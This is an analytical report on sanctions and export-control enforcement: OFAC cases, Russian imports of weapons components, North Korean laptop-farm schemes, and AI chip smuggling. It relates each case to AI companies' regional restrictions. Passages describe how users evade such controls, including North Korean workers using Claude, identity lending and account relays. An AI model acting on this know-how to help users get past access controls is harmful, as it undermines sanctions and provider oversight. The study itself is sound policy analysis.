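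Exodus is an American company that makes wallet software. Its terms prohibited use in embargoed countries, but for much of the period it had no practical way to enforce them. The wallet connected customers to outside exchanges. One of these exchanges began blocking Iranian IP addresses in 2018, and Iranians who could no longer trade wrote to Exodus for help. OFAC (2025) found that on 12 occasions, support staff told users that the block was due to US sanctions or other US laws, then recommended a VPN anyway. The VPNs got these users past the exchange's block.

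OFAC counted 254 occasions on which Exodus had supported users who said they were in Iran. The base penalty was $1,000 for each of 242 occasions and $377,700 for each of the other 12, in which staff knowingly helped users get around the block. Those 12 emails or conversations accounted for 95% of the total base penalty. Exodus settled for $3,103,360, including $630,000 that it agreed to spend on better controls.

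### Resellers, hidden owners and the 50 percent rule

From 2012 to 2019, Microsoft sold software in Russia through resellers, who did not always identify the final customers. Even when they did, Microsoft's screening system failed to combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in its separate databases. The system also missed the Russian and Chinese spellings of sanctioned companies' names, although many customers placed orders in those scripts.

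Some Microsoft employees in Russia used a pseudonym to arrange orders for a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian construction firm after Microsoft's screening had rejected the subsidiary. In all, OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 violations worth $12.1 million, which benefited more than 100 sanctioned parties. Microsoft paid OFAC $2,980,265.86 and reached a separate settlement with the Commerce Department. Once Microsoft found the sanctioned customers, it could deactivate their licence keys, which a seller of ordinary goods can't do.

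Microsoft's screening, which looked for names on the sanctions list, also missed unlisted companies that belonged to people on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is itself sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, so two sanctioned owners with 25% each are enough.

The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a sanctioned businessman owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is also sanctioned, although his indirect share of B is only a quarter. If he owns 49% of A and has no other stake in either company, the rule covers neither, even if he runs both, because it is based on ownership rather than control.

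An owner near the threshold can therefore sell a few shares to a business partner and keep running the company. He can also put shares in the name of a nominee, who holds them on his behalf. The shares still count as his under the rule, but a company register may show only the nominee. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can further hide his ownership, especially if it is registered somewhere that doesn't publish owners' names. Enforcing Anthropic's rule against companies with owners in unsupported regions requires the same kind of ownership information.

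Even public information about who owns a company can take a long time to reach a screening system. Interactive Brokers handled 18 trades in the shares of a Chinese irrigation company after OFAC sanctioned the paramilitary organisation that owned at least half of it. The broker obtained the ownership data late, and the last of these trades took place 16 months after the sanctions began.

Sometimes a company knows who the hidden owner is. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown Inc for Sanctions Violations* describes a New York property manager that accepted 24 payments on behalf of a British Virgin Islands company ultimately owned by Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned Russian businessman. OFAC had told Gracetown directly in 2018 not to deal with Deripaska or his property, so Gracetown had much more warning than a company that saw only an unfamiliar name on a payment.

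The Commerce Department issued a similar rule extending its export controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. For now, exporters have to apply different ownership tests for financial sanctions and export controls.

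### Slack and GitHub

Slack, a workplace messaging service, blocked too many users in December 2018, when it closed accounts it had linked to Iran and other embargoed places. Some belonged to people who lived in countries such as Canada and had only visited Iran. Some of these users accused Slack of discriminating against Iranians. Slack replied that it had relied on IP addresses and had no information about its users' nationality. Within days, it apologised and restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake.

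Geolocation errors also add up under a rule based on past connections. Suppose a database wrongly places one login in 10,000 in an embargoed country. If the errors are independent, someone who logs in 1,000 times has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing there at least once. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Under a rule that checks only the current connection, each error blocks the user from one session instead of the account.

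Slack said it would switch to blocking connections from embargoed countries but leave the accounts open, so that travellers could log in again once they had left. Kraken, which had blocked too little because it checked location only at sign-up, adopted much the same remedy.

In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores software projects, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea. They could still use public projects, but they lost access to private ones and to paid services. GitHub said it estimated location from IP addresses and payment history, among other things, and did not use nationality. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company understood the law to forbid warning users in advance, so some developers lost access to their own work without notice. They could regain access by making the work public, but this was little help to developers who needed to keep their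 code confidential.

Users whose location GitHub had misidentified could appeal. The company warned that traveling to a restricted region might affect a user's account, and that the user might have to appeal after leaving. The burden of correcting mistakes therefore fell on permitted users, though the process was at least public.

Appeals did not help people who actually lived in Iran, because GitHub had located them correctly. They had to wait until January 2021, when GitHub obtained an OFAC licence, a formal exemption from the sanctions, to offer its full service there. GitHub said this took two years. GitHub believed the law had required its restrictions on these users until then, but the government evidently decided that the sanctions did not need them.

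A company can't count on such exemptions lasting. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) announced a change in licensing policy on 10 September 2026, as part of a new campaign of economic pressure on Iran.

### Does strict liability cause over-blocking?

In economic theory, penalties for blocking too little should lead companies to block some permitted users. A company that serves a prohibited user may have to pay a penalty, while one that turns away a permitted user normally loses only that user's business. If that business is worth little, the company will refuse even people who are very unlikely to be prohibited.

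TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the 481 trades, or about $4 each, and paid a penalty of about $2,300 for each. Let *v* be the revenue from a trade, *L* the penalty if the trade is prohibited, *d* the chance that the company has to pay it, and *q* the chance that the customer is prohibited. On average the company gains *v* − *qdL* by accepting the trade, so it loses money whenever *q* is greater than *v*/(*dL*). With TradeStation's figures, this threshold is about 0.18% if the company expects to pay every time. A company that refused every group of customers above the threshold could turn away about 550 permitted customers for each prohibited one. If it expects to pay only one time in ten, it could turn away about 55.

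The calculation overstates the risk for a careful company, because TradeStation's penalty partly reflected a year of neglect. OFAC had responded to TradeStation's earlier blocking faults with only a letter. Penalties per transaction also vary widely. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that ShapeShift, a defunct cryptocurrency exchange, paid $750,000 for more than 17,000 transactions, or less than $45 each.

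The next table compares what companies paid with the value of the transactions. The $120 million figure for Interactive Brokers is inferred from its base penalty.

| Company and year of settlement | Violations | Transaction value | Reported itself | Paid | Paid per dollar of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, 2020 | 183 | $9,128 | no | $98,830 | $10.83 |
| BitPay, 2021 | 2,102 | $129,000 | no | $507,375 | $3.95 |
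| Kraken, 2022 | 826 | $1.68 million | yes | $362,159 | $0.22 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 1,339 | $12.1 million | yes | $2.98 million | $0.25 |
| Binance, 2023 | 1,667,153 | $706 million | no | $969 million | $1.37 |
| Interactive Brokers, 2025 | 12,367 | about $120 million | yes | $11.8 million | $0.10 |
| Exodus, 2025 | 254 | not given | no | $3.10 million | – |
| TradeStation, 2026 | 481 | $4.4 million | yes | $1.11 million | $0.25 |

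The companies that reported themselves paid 10 to 25 cents per dollar, while the others with a known figure paid more than a dollar. A company worried about penalties therefore has good reason to search its old records for prohibited users and report them, as well as to block more people.

OFAC also seldom brings these cases. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide, counted 14 public enforcement actions across all industries in 2025, and five in 2026 before it went to press. In each settlement in the table, OFAC concluded that the company had been careless or worse, and none involved a company that took reasonable care but was fooled by a well-disguised customer. Strict liability therefore looks less strict in practice than in law, although a cautious legal department may not want to rely on OFAC's restraint.

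OFAC responds to the criticism of over-blocking by saying that screening should be proportionate to risk. In the Kraken case, it said that a suitable compliance programme depends on the company's size, products, customers and the places it serves. In the Exodus case, it added that no single programme suits every business. On this view, a small company with few foreign customers doesn't need the same checks as a global broker, and it doesn't need to close customers' accounts just because they have visited Iran.

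This is a reasonable reply, but a proportionate programme can reduce a company's penalty without removing its liability. OFAC's advice in individual cases also encourages more checking. After the BitPay case, OFAC stressed the importance of screening "all available information" about customers' locations, and it used similar words about Interactive Brokers four years later. The settlements list what a company did to keep prohibited users out, but not how many permitted users it blocked.

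Companies can carefully review doubtful cases instead of blocking everyone their software flags, but this takes staff, and reviewers can make mistakes. In 2018, Interactive Brokers' software correctly flagged a customer who was on the sanctions list, but an employee dismissed the alert as a false positive. The next year, the company took more than a month to block another customer after an alert, partly because it lacked the staff to review alerts quickly, and in that time it processed two transfers for him worth about $339,000. A company can avoid both the cost of reviewing alerts and the risk of wrongly clearing someone by refusing everyone the software flags.

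Slack's case suggests that strict liability only partly explains why companies block users by mistake. The law had not changed when Slack replaced account closures with temporary blocks, so the closures must have been Slack's choice or mistake. Fear of a penalty may have made it act hastily, but it could have complied with less harm to its users from the start.

Restrictions can also outlast the sanctions that might have justified them. OFAC's Syrian sanctions regulations ended on 1 July 2025, yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still left Syria off their lists of supported countries in 2026. They may have had other reasons, such as export controls or difficulty collecting payments. But a company that doesn't expect to earn much in Syria has little reason to pay a lawyer to find out whether it can now serve people there.

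## Western electronics that reached Russia after 2022

A chip can pass through several distributors before someone ships it to Russia, so the chipmaker often has no record of the customer it should have refused, whereas a bank usually has some record. Export controls on electronics therefore depend heavily on sellers in countries that never agreed to them.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and eight other governments banned exports to Russia of goods ranging from luxury clothing to semiconductors. The banned trade had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value, according to *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). American controls can also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

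From this list, the governments chose 50 product categories that Russian weapons depend on and called them the Common High Priority (CHP) items. Investigators had found many of them in missiles and drones on the battlefield. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) describe six tiers in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. The top tier contains the integrated circuits in precision-guided weapons, which Russia cannot make. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings, optical components and computer-controlled machine tools. The three researchers work at the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv that has argued for tougher enforcement.

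### Counting goods that Russia no longer reports

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers mostly add up what other countries report selling to it. These totals miss some trade. The United Arab Emirates, to which an earlier KSE study traced about 5% of Russia's priority imports in 2023, publishes no figures by product. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Countries under Western pressure also have a reason to hide what they sell to Russia. Some researchers have instead used Russian customs records of individual shipments, but these have been incomplete since 2023.

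Third-country rerouting is harder to measure, because a rise in German exports to Kyrgyzstan may only mean that Kyrgyz people are buying more. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) addresses this by combining three comparisons: exports to Russia's neighbours with exports to the rest of the world, the months before the sanctions with the months after, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Suppose that European exports of sanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan rise by 90% and exports of other goods there rise by 40%, while both rise by 10% in the rest of the world. Kyrgyz economic growth could explain the 40%, but it should have raised exports of both kinds of goods about equally, so the extra 50 points for sanctioned goods suggest rerouting.

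British and EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 30% relative to exports of other goods. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border with few checks. But the increase replaced only about 10% of the direct trade that Russia had lost. In a later version of *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) put the share below 10%, though it was over 50% for many individual products. About half of the additional exports never appeared in the import records of their declared destination. Many of these goods probably entered Russia on the way and stayed there.

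The method works best on small economies. Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates import so many electronics for themselves that shipments sent on to Russia hardly change their totals. The 10% estimate therefore leaves out these routes, which may be busier than the ones it includes.

*Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) uses Russian customs records to divide Russia's priority imports in 2023 by origin. Chinese producers supplied 59.7%. Factories in the sanctioning countries made 14.2%, which reached Russia through places such as China, Turkey and the Emirates. Companies based in the sanctioning countries made another 24.9% elsewhere. Western and allied companies' products therefore made up about 39% of these imports, and most of them had never entered a sanctioning country.

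### Collapse and recovery

Russia's priority imports fell almost immediately to well under half of their pre-invasion average. Russia had partly prepared for this. Its purchases of top-tier chips from the Netherlands, its main supplier, had been about $20 million a month in 2021 and jumped to $63 million that December.

Chupilkin and colleagues found that new supply routes through China and Turkey took about two to four months to appear. Turkish exports to Russia dropped in March and April 2022 and reached a record later that year. By late 2022, Chinese suppliers had restored much of Russia's supply of priority goods. China supplied 25 to 30% of these goods before the war and has supplied about 75% since 2023. Because China never joined the controls, much of this increase reflects a switch to a legal supplier rather than evasion.

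The recovery varied by product. Hong Kong became the largest source of top-tier chips, but Risinger and colleagues found that its shipments barely made up for even the lost Dutch ones. Machine tools are the only tier that Russia now imports more of than before the controls. A later edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found little sign of large-scale rerouting through Russia's customs union. However, another report, covered by bne IntelliNews, found that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025.

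KSE's publications give different estimates of how far imports recovered overall. The KSE Institute (2024) counted $8.77 billion of priority imports in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before sanctions. The 2026 editions conclude that imports fell by more than half for an extended period and never returned to pre-war levels. The earlier estimate used Russian customs records, while the later ones rely on trading partners' reports, which omit a meaningful amount of trade, as Risinger and colleagues acknowledge. The 10% figure is probably closer to the truth for 2023, but nobody can repeat the calculation for later years without complete customs records.

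### Higher prices as a sign of partial success

Dollar totals also depend on price, so a rise in the value of trade does not by itself show that the controls failed. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, cites research at the Bank of Finland on China's ball-bearing exports to Russia. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of these exports rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02). At the 2024 price, Russian buyers' 2021 spending would have bought about half as many bearings.

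If controls raise the price by a fraction *m*, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + *m*) of the earlier quantity, so controls can reduce supply even when every shipment arrives. A lasting mark-up is also a sign that something is keeping competitors out, since a seller who could supply Russia freely would normally undercut the others. Researchers therefore treat mark-ups as a rough measure of enforcement, and they can do the same with smuggled AI chips or access sold by relays.

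*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that prices of sanctioned goods often rose drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared the prices that Russia and other buyers paid for the same product from the same country. The estimates in the table differ greatly, partly because researchers compare Russia's prices with different baselines.

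| Goods | Compared with | Mark-up | What a fixed budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods from China, 2024 (Ma) | the price in 2021 | 87% | 53% |
| Priority goods from countries without sanctions, 2022 to mid-2024 (Emlinger and Lefebvre) | prices before the invasion, allowing for changes elsewhere | 122% | 45% |
| Priority goods from China, 2025 (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | what China's other customers pay | about 300% | 25% |
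| Priority goods from all suppliers, most of the war (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | the world price | under 50% | over 67% |

The last two rows can both be right, even though China supplies most of the goods in each, because they compare Russia's prices with different baselines. If a Chinese part costs $1 in other markets, the world average is $3 and Russia pays $4, the mark-up is 300% over the Chinese price elsewhere and 33% over the world average. Russia also buys some radio and networking equipment from suppliers outside China at less than the world price.

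The controls explain only part of the 300%. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other customers did, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller quantities. The 87% rise is easier to interpret. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) reported that prices of similar Chinese goods sent to other countries rose by 9% over the same period. (Ma describes the 9% as the rise in prices that other countries charged Russia, but this fits poorly with the 25 to 55% increases he reports for Turkey.) After allowing for that 9%, Russia's price rose by about 72%, so a fixed budget bought about 42% less.

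Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general price increase to sellers who took larger profits once Western competitors had left. They found no clear evidence that the cost of reselling Western goods explained it. For priority goods, the explanation seems somewhat different. They estimate that exporters in countries without sanctions raised their prices by about 45%, while the ratio of the price at the Russian border to the exporter's price rose by 53%. Multiplied together, these give the 122% increase (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). Slightly more than half of the increase arose between the seller and the border, from freight, insurance and possibly middlemen.

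A mark-up hurts a buyer less when the part is a small share of the final product's cost. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 of chips, quadrupling the price of the chips adds only 1.5% to the cost of the missile. War can also raise prices without any controls, because the army needs more parts and insurers charge more. The average price of a category also rises if buyers choose better models within it. Emlinger and Lefebvre found no difference in price increases between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods as a whole, which suggests that the war accounts for much of the general rise. Priority goods were an exception, but the army also wanted those goods most.

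### Threatening the banks

The American government couldn't order a Chinese bank to stop handling payments for Russian factories, but it could threaten to cut the bank off from the dollar. Penalties on third parties for dealing with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions. On 22 December 2023, President Biden authorised OFAC to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that a bank could be liable even if it acted unknowingly.

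Major Chinese banks then began to restrict payments from Russia. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were nearly 16% lower than a year earlier. That figure covers all goods, so the banks were evidently also refusing payments for a lot of ordinary trade, much as companies that fear OFAC's penalties sometimes refuse permitted customers.

India is the most dramatic case. In 2023 it sold Russia about $1 million to $10 million a month of priority goods in the tier that covers electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. The American deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned India's banking association in July, but sales still rose to $137 million in August. In September they fell about 95%, to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the warning, but think Russian and Indian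 efforts to balance their trade also contributed.

The effect did not last as long in China. bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working, but yet to affect trade* cited an assessment by the Polish research centre OSW that disruptions lasted only a few months, until traders found new ways to pay. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most, while large Chinese and Russian companies kept finding workarounds. Russia's total imports fell by about 8% in the first eight months of 2024. Risinger and Hilgenstock also found no immediate jump in the prices that China charged Russia for priority goods after the December order, although a jump would be expected if the order had made those goods much scarcer.

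One reason may be that the United States seldom carried out its threat against banks. It sanctioned hundreds of other intermediaries. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, counted 529 people and companies across 55 third countries, but reported that as of March 2025 OFAC had not imposed secondary sanctions of this kind on any foreign bank. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank could have stopped American companies from paying their Chinese suppliers, as Deccan Herald pointed out, so large banks had some reason to doubt the threat.

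In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) used a trade model to test ways of closing the loopholes and found that targeted secondary sanctions reduce Russia's imports of critical technology. Such a model can't predict whether a government would accept the damage to its own trade. The threat of secondary sanctions also depends almost entirely on the United States. The EU regards them as a breach of international law, though Hilgenstock notes that it has cautiously begun to use similar measures.

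### Did the controls fail?

The case that the sanctions failed rests mainly on what reached Russia's weapons factories. Russia's imports of priority goods in 2023 were only 10% below their earlier level, and Ukrainian investigators still regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculated that for 73% of priority product categories, suppliers in other countries had fully replaced the lost imports by 2023. They measured quantities, so higher prices can't explain the result. However, their figure gives unimportant parts the same weight as processors. The replacements may also have been worse, since before the war the sanctioning countries' goods cost on average 78% more than goods of the same type from other countries.

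People who think the sanctions did lasting harm point to prices and the performance of Russian companies. If average prices had risen by 50%, a 10% fall in spending would mean that Russia received 40% fewer goods (0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6). Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs data to compare sanctioned products with others before and after the invasion. They found that direct imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned their export fell by 55%. Total imports of those products, including rerouted goods and replacements, were down by 27% through 2023.

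Egorov and colleagues also studied the companies that had relied on these imports. These companies' output fell by 14%, and neither competitors nor new firms made up the loss. Firms in the military supply chain had similar declines, which suggests that the army did not simply outbid civilian manufacturers and leave them to bear the shortage.

The 27% figure covers all sanctioned products, while the 10% figure covers only the priority list. They also use different baselines. The 10% figure compares wartime imports with peacetime ones, but Russia needed far more of these parts once it was at war, so the figure probably understates how much the controls held back. The controls fairly clearly made Russia poorer and its factories less productive in the first two years. The evidence that this harm has lasted is weaker, because it comes mostly from prices, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found that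 the overall mark-up has recently declined. They have not established why. Russia may have found cheaper routes, or it may be competing less fiercely for the same parts.

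## North Korean workers who passed as remote employees elsewhere

North Korea has used intermediaries to sell its programmers' labour, whereas Russia needed them to import goods. The US embargo cuts North Korea off from American customers and banks, so its government has sent thousands of programmers abroad, many of them to Chinese cities near the border, where they pose as Americans and take remote jobs with American companies. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America vs. Jin Sung-Il*, the North Korean government keeps up to 90% of its overseas workers' wages. The United Nations estimates the revenue at $250 million to $600 million a year, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*.

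An American company usually mails a new remote employee a laptop and expects it to connect from the employee's home. In this scheme, a helper in the United States receives the laptop and keeps it running at home, while the North Korean worker controls it remotely from China. The employer sees its own computer on an ordinary household connection. Investigators call a house with many of these laptops a laptop farm.

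A laptop farm works like a residential proxy, except that the device is genuine as well as the address. As with a relay, measuring network delay probably wouldn't expose it.

### How one man held 13 jobs

The worker also needs an American identity, which he can steal, forge or borrow. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who worked at a nail salon in Maryland, lent his own. Vong told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had approached him through a mobile game and told him he could make money legally by getting programming jobs and handing over his login details. James lived in Shenyang, in north-eastern China, and prosecutors think he was probably North Korean.

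The US Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes one of the jobs. On 30 January 2023, James sent a Virginia technology company a résumé in Vong's name for a post open only to US citizens. The résumé listed a degree and 16 years of experience as a software developer, but Vong had neither. A senior developer at the company then interviewed someone by video and recommended him. Court records suggest the interviewee was a North Korean worker posing as Vong.

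The real Vong appeared for the final interview on 28 March. He held up his Maryland driving licence and his US passport to the camera, and the chief executive hired him. Both documents were genuine and his face matched them, so he would have passed even a perfect identity check.

The company assigned Vong to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that government agencies use to manage sensitive national defence information. It sent him a laptop, and the FAA authorised a card that would give him access to government buildings and systems. James did the work from China until July, and somebody posing as Vong attended the daily video meetings. The company paid more than $28,000 in wages.

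The scheme ended when the company applied for a secret-level security clearance for Vong, learned that he might have another job, and fired him for it. The chief executive showed Vong's picture to the senior developer only after the firing, and the developer said that this was not the man he had interviewed or worked with. Each of them had taken a screenshot during the interview he conducted, so the company, like the cryptocurrency companies that OFAC fined, already had the evidence and could have discovered the switch in March by comparing the two pictures.

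At least 13 companies employed Vong between 2021 and 2024 and paid him more than $970,000 in all. If he had lent his identity for only one job, the clearance check would have found no second employer, and the arrangement might have lasted much longer. In December 2025, a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

### Stolen identities and larger laptop farms

Other helpers served many workers at once. In the largest case in the table, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. The money column shows what the schemes earned or what employers paid, depending on the case.

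| Helper | US companies deceived | Identities used | Money from employers | Helpers' pay | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong | at least 13 | his own | over $970,000 | not given | 15 months |
| Chapman | 309 | 68 | over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | over 100 | over 80 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000, among six people | 108 and 92 months |
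| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | at least 1 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | at least 64 | not given | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |

Chapman labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the stolen identity used with it. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that she became so busy that she hired two assistants. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops. She had sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad. Some checks did work. *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (IRS, 2025) notes that the workers also applied to two US government agencies, generally without success.

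In the Wang case, a worker used the identity of a real American, "Thomas H.", to apply to a software firm in California in late 2022. He sent it a fake driving licence and Social Security card, got the job, and signed the official form that confirms a person's right to work in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, the group had also used a commercial background-check service to look up more than 700 Americans. This let them confirm an identity's details before using it with an employer, who might well run a similar check.

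Prince supplied "certified" workers through his own staffing company, which put several firms between the worker and the business that used his work. One North Korean applied to an IT company, signed a contract with a staffing firm and ended up working on a large retailer's phone app. Prosecutors say he used the identity of a Mexican citizen living in Sweden, who had agreed to lend it. The retailer had to rely on other companies' checks, much as a model developer does when a customer comes through a reseller.

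The announcements of these sentences describe searches and seized computers, but not how investigators first identified each house. Other evidence suggests that reusing equipment exposes many schemes. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who rented out accounts in other people's names, managed as many as 871 identities. According to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), one of his customers asked him to move a laptop from one of his farms to Chapman's, which connected the two operations. The security company CrowdStrike, which assisted investigators in a later case, found workers using the same disguised device for several jobs.

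Employers can look for smaller inconsistencies. The law firm Skadden's guide *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists a claimed home address that doesn't match the identity document or the laptop's delivery address, and a reluctance to join unplanned video calls. But many honest people have recently moved or dislike video calls. The FBI warned in October 2026 that no single sign identifies these workers and that blunt filters would reject qualified applicants.

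### The raids of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, which yielded about 200 computers. According to the department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*, agents carried out 21 of the searches in one week that June. The other eight appear to be those they made in the Wang case in October 2024.

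Judges sentenced the Wangs in April 2026, and Knoot and Prince in May. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* lists Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth American laptop farmers sentenced in five months.

That September, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that prosecutors also indicted 14 people, including two Americans who had been arrested. Prosecutors allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies and collected about $3 million. Agents seized fewer than five devices per home on average in Texas, compared with about seven in the earlier searches. Helpers may be keeping fewer machines to attract less attention, but two rounds of searches are weak evidence of a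 trend.

The schemes in the table and the October indictment together brought in about $27 million from 2019 to 2025, little more than a tenth of the UN's lowest estimate for a single year. The UN figure covers more than these kinds of American jobs, but the prosecutions have clearly reached only a small part of the trade. CrowdStrike expected the Texas raids to have a limited effect, mostly near the homes that agents searched. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported in August that one of the workers had got a job at an unnamed federal agency.

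The organisers are also much harder to catch than the helpers. Eight of the people charged alongside the Wangs were still at large when the two men were sentenced. For such people, the government relies on rewards for information and further sanctions. In October 2026, for example, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians accused of laundering the workers' pay (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

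### Workers who needed Claude to do the job

Anthropic (2025) disclosed in August that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. According to heise online's *Threat report*, many of them lacked the skills for these jobs and consulted Claude constantly, both to apply and to do the work.

These workers were therefore evading both Anthropic's regional restrictions and US sanctions. The sanctions forbid services to the North Korean government anywhere in the world, so moving to a supported country would not have made the workers permitted customers. Once hired, some may not have needed their own Claude accounts. If an employer gives its programmers access to a model, a worker who controls one of the employer's laptops gets that access too, and the AI company sees only a legitimate American business.

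Losing access to Claude should hurt a worker who can't do the job without it more than one who uses it only to save time. But the worker who depends on Claude could switch to another model or pay someone else to do the work. The FBI says North Koreans increasingly get jobs with Western companies and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do the work for a fraction of the salary.

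### When a real person lends an identity

As employers have adopted stricter checks, North Korean workers have started paying Americans for more help in passing them. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) describes a new FBI advisory on these helpers, some of whom appear on camera in interviews and meetings, while others give fingerprints or take drug tests. A fingerprint check means employers collect more private data from every honest applicant, yet a North Korean worker can get past it by paying a helper a little more.

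Identity theft also harms uninvolved people. Chapman's scheme left some of the 68 Americans with false tax debts, and one could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

Employers' checks on documents and laptop locations still force a sanctioned government to recruit people whom American police can arrest. Without these checks, the workers would have needed far fewer helpers. Each helper has to be paid, may keep records and may talk to investigators.

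It is less clear whether prison sentences deter new helpers. Knoot earned $15,100 for about a year of hosting laptops and then received an 18-month sentence, so he presumably didn't expect to be caught. Chapman told the FBI she did not know North Korea was involved. According to the advisory, recruiters look for Americans who are short of money and often pretend to be Chinese workers who need a temporary US presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. The threat of prison does little to deter people who believe these stories.

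A person who lends an identity for an AI account could defeat an identity check in the same way, but the economics are different. One of the North Korean workers in Prince's case expected a salary of $120,000 a year. In the cases with known figures, helpers received between 1% and 14% of the money, leaving most of it for the workers and their government. Suppose a helper wants $10,000 a year to maintain a model account that costs $200 a month. That fee would be about 8% of the worker's salary but more than four times the price of the account, so few individual users would pay it. A relay that shared the account among 500 customers could recover the fee by charging each of them $20 a year, and a laboratory that wanted the outputs for distillation might not care about the cost.

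A helper could also charge much less for an AI account, since showing a passport once takes a few minutes and hosting a laptop can go on for years. The helper would also be less likely to be caught, because nobody at a model provider talks to the customer every day and might notice a different face.

American prosecutors would have less power over people who help users evade AI companies' geographic limits than over those who helped the North Koreans. The North Koreans needed helpers in the United States because their employers wanted American workers, but AI companies accept customers from much of the world, so these helpers could live elsewhere. The North Koreans' helpers also defrauded employers and, in many cases, used stolen identities. Someone in Brazil who lends a passport so that a student in China can use Claude may have violated only Anthropic's terms of service.

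## AI chips that reached China by smuggling and by remote rental

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced American AI chip can pay a smuggler for one, or it can rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. US export controls have prohibited the smuggling since 2022 but did not restrict rental until 19 November 2026. Renting a chip is much like using a hosted model, because the customer sends data to someone else's machine and gets results back. The attempt to control rental is therefore the closer precedent for AI companies' geographic restrictions.

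### The chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022 and strengthened the restrictions on 17 October 2023. According to BIS, the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips.

A control based only on a chip's destination would let a Chinese company buy chips for its office in Singapore. BIS therefore also requires a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes June 2026 guidance restating this requirement, and advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each buyer. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre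 operators to stop using chips they already had.

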